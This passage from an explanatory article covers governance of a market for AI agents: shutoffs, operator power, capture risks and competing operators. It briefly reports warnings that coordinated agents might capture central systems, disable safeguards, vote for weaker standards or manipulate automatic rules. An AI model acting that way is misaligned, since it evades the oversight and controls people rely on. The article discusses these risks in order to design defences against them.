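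Some agent activity would stay outside the market. Baxi compares this with finance, where people who trade off exchanges still use exchange prices, and predicts that customers will gradually move valuable work to certified agents because they fail less often. But off-exchange trading stops during a market-wide halt because regulators require it. Agents outside the market might likewise need a few basic legal duties, such as having a known owner and a working shutoff.

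### Who would control the operator

A body that can freeze any agent, seize its stake and remove its identity would have great power over the companies that depend on agents. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or a group of advanced agents, might capture the central systems and disable the safeguards or turn them into weapons. Central systems can also fail under an honest operator, as CME Group's data centre did in 2025.

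The risk depends on how the standards are set. Baxi expects that if a central authority sets them, large companies will influence it; if members vote on them, coordinated agents will vote for weaker ones; and if a formula sets them automatically, agents will manipulate it.

The DeepMind design spreads some of the power by giving several independent bodies the authority to investigate and intervene. It also divides the market into sections with monitored connections between them. Governments could go further and license several competing operators under common rules, as they do with share exchanges. The rules would need to set a firm minimum level of checks, or owners would move their agents to whichever operator checked least. Competition would protect the bakery from an operator's breakdown only if its agent could switch quickly, so a second operator would have to accept the identity and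 certificates issued by the first.
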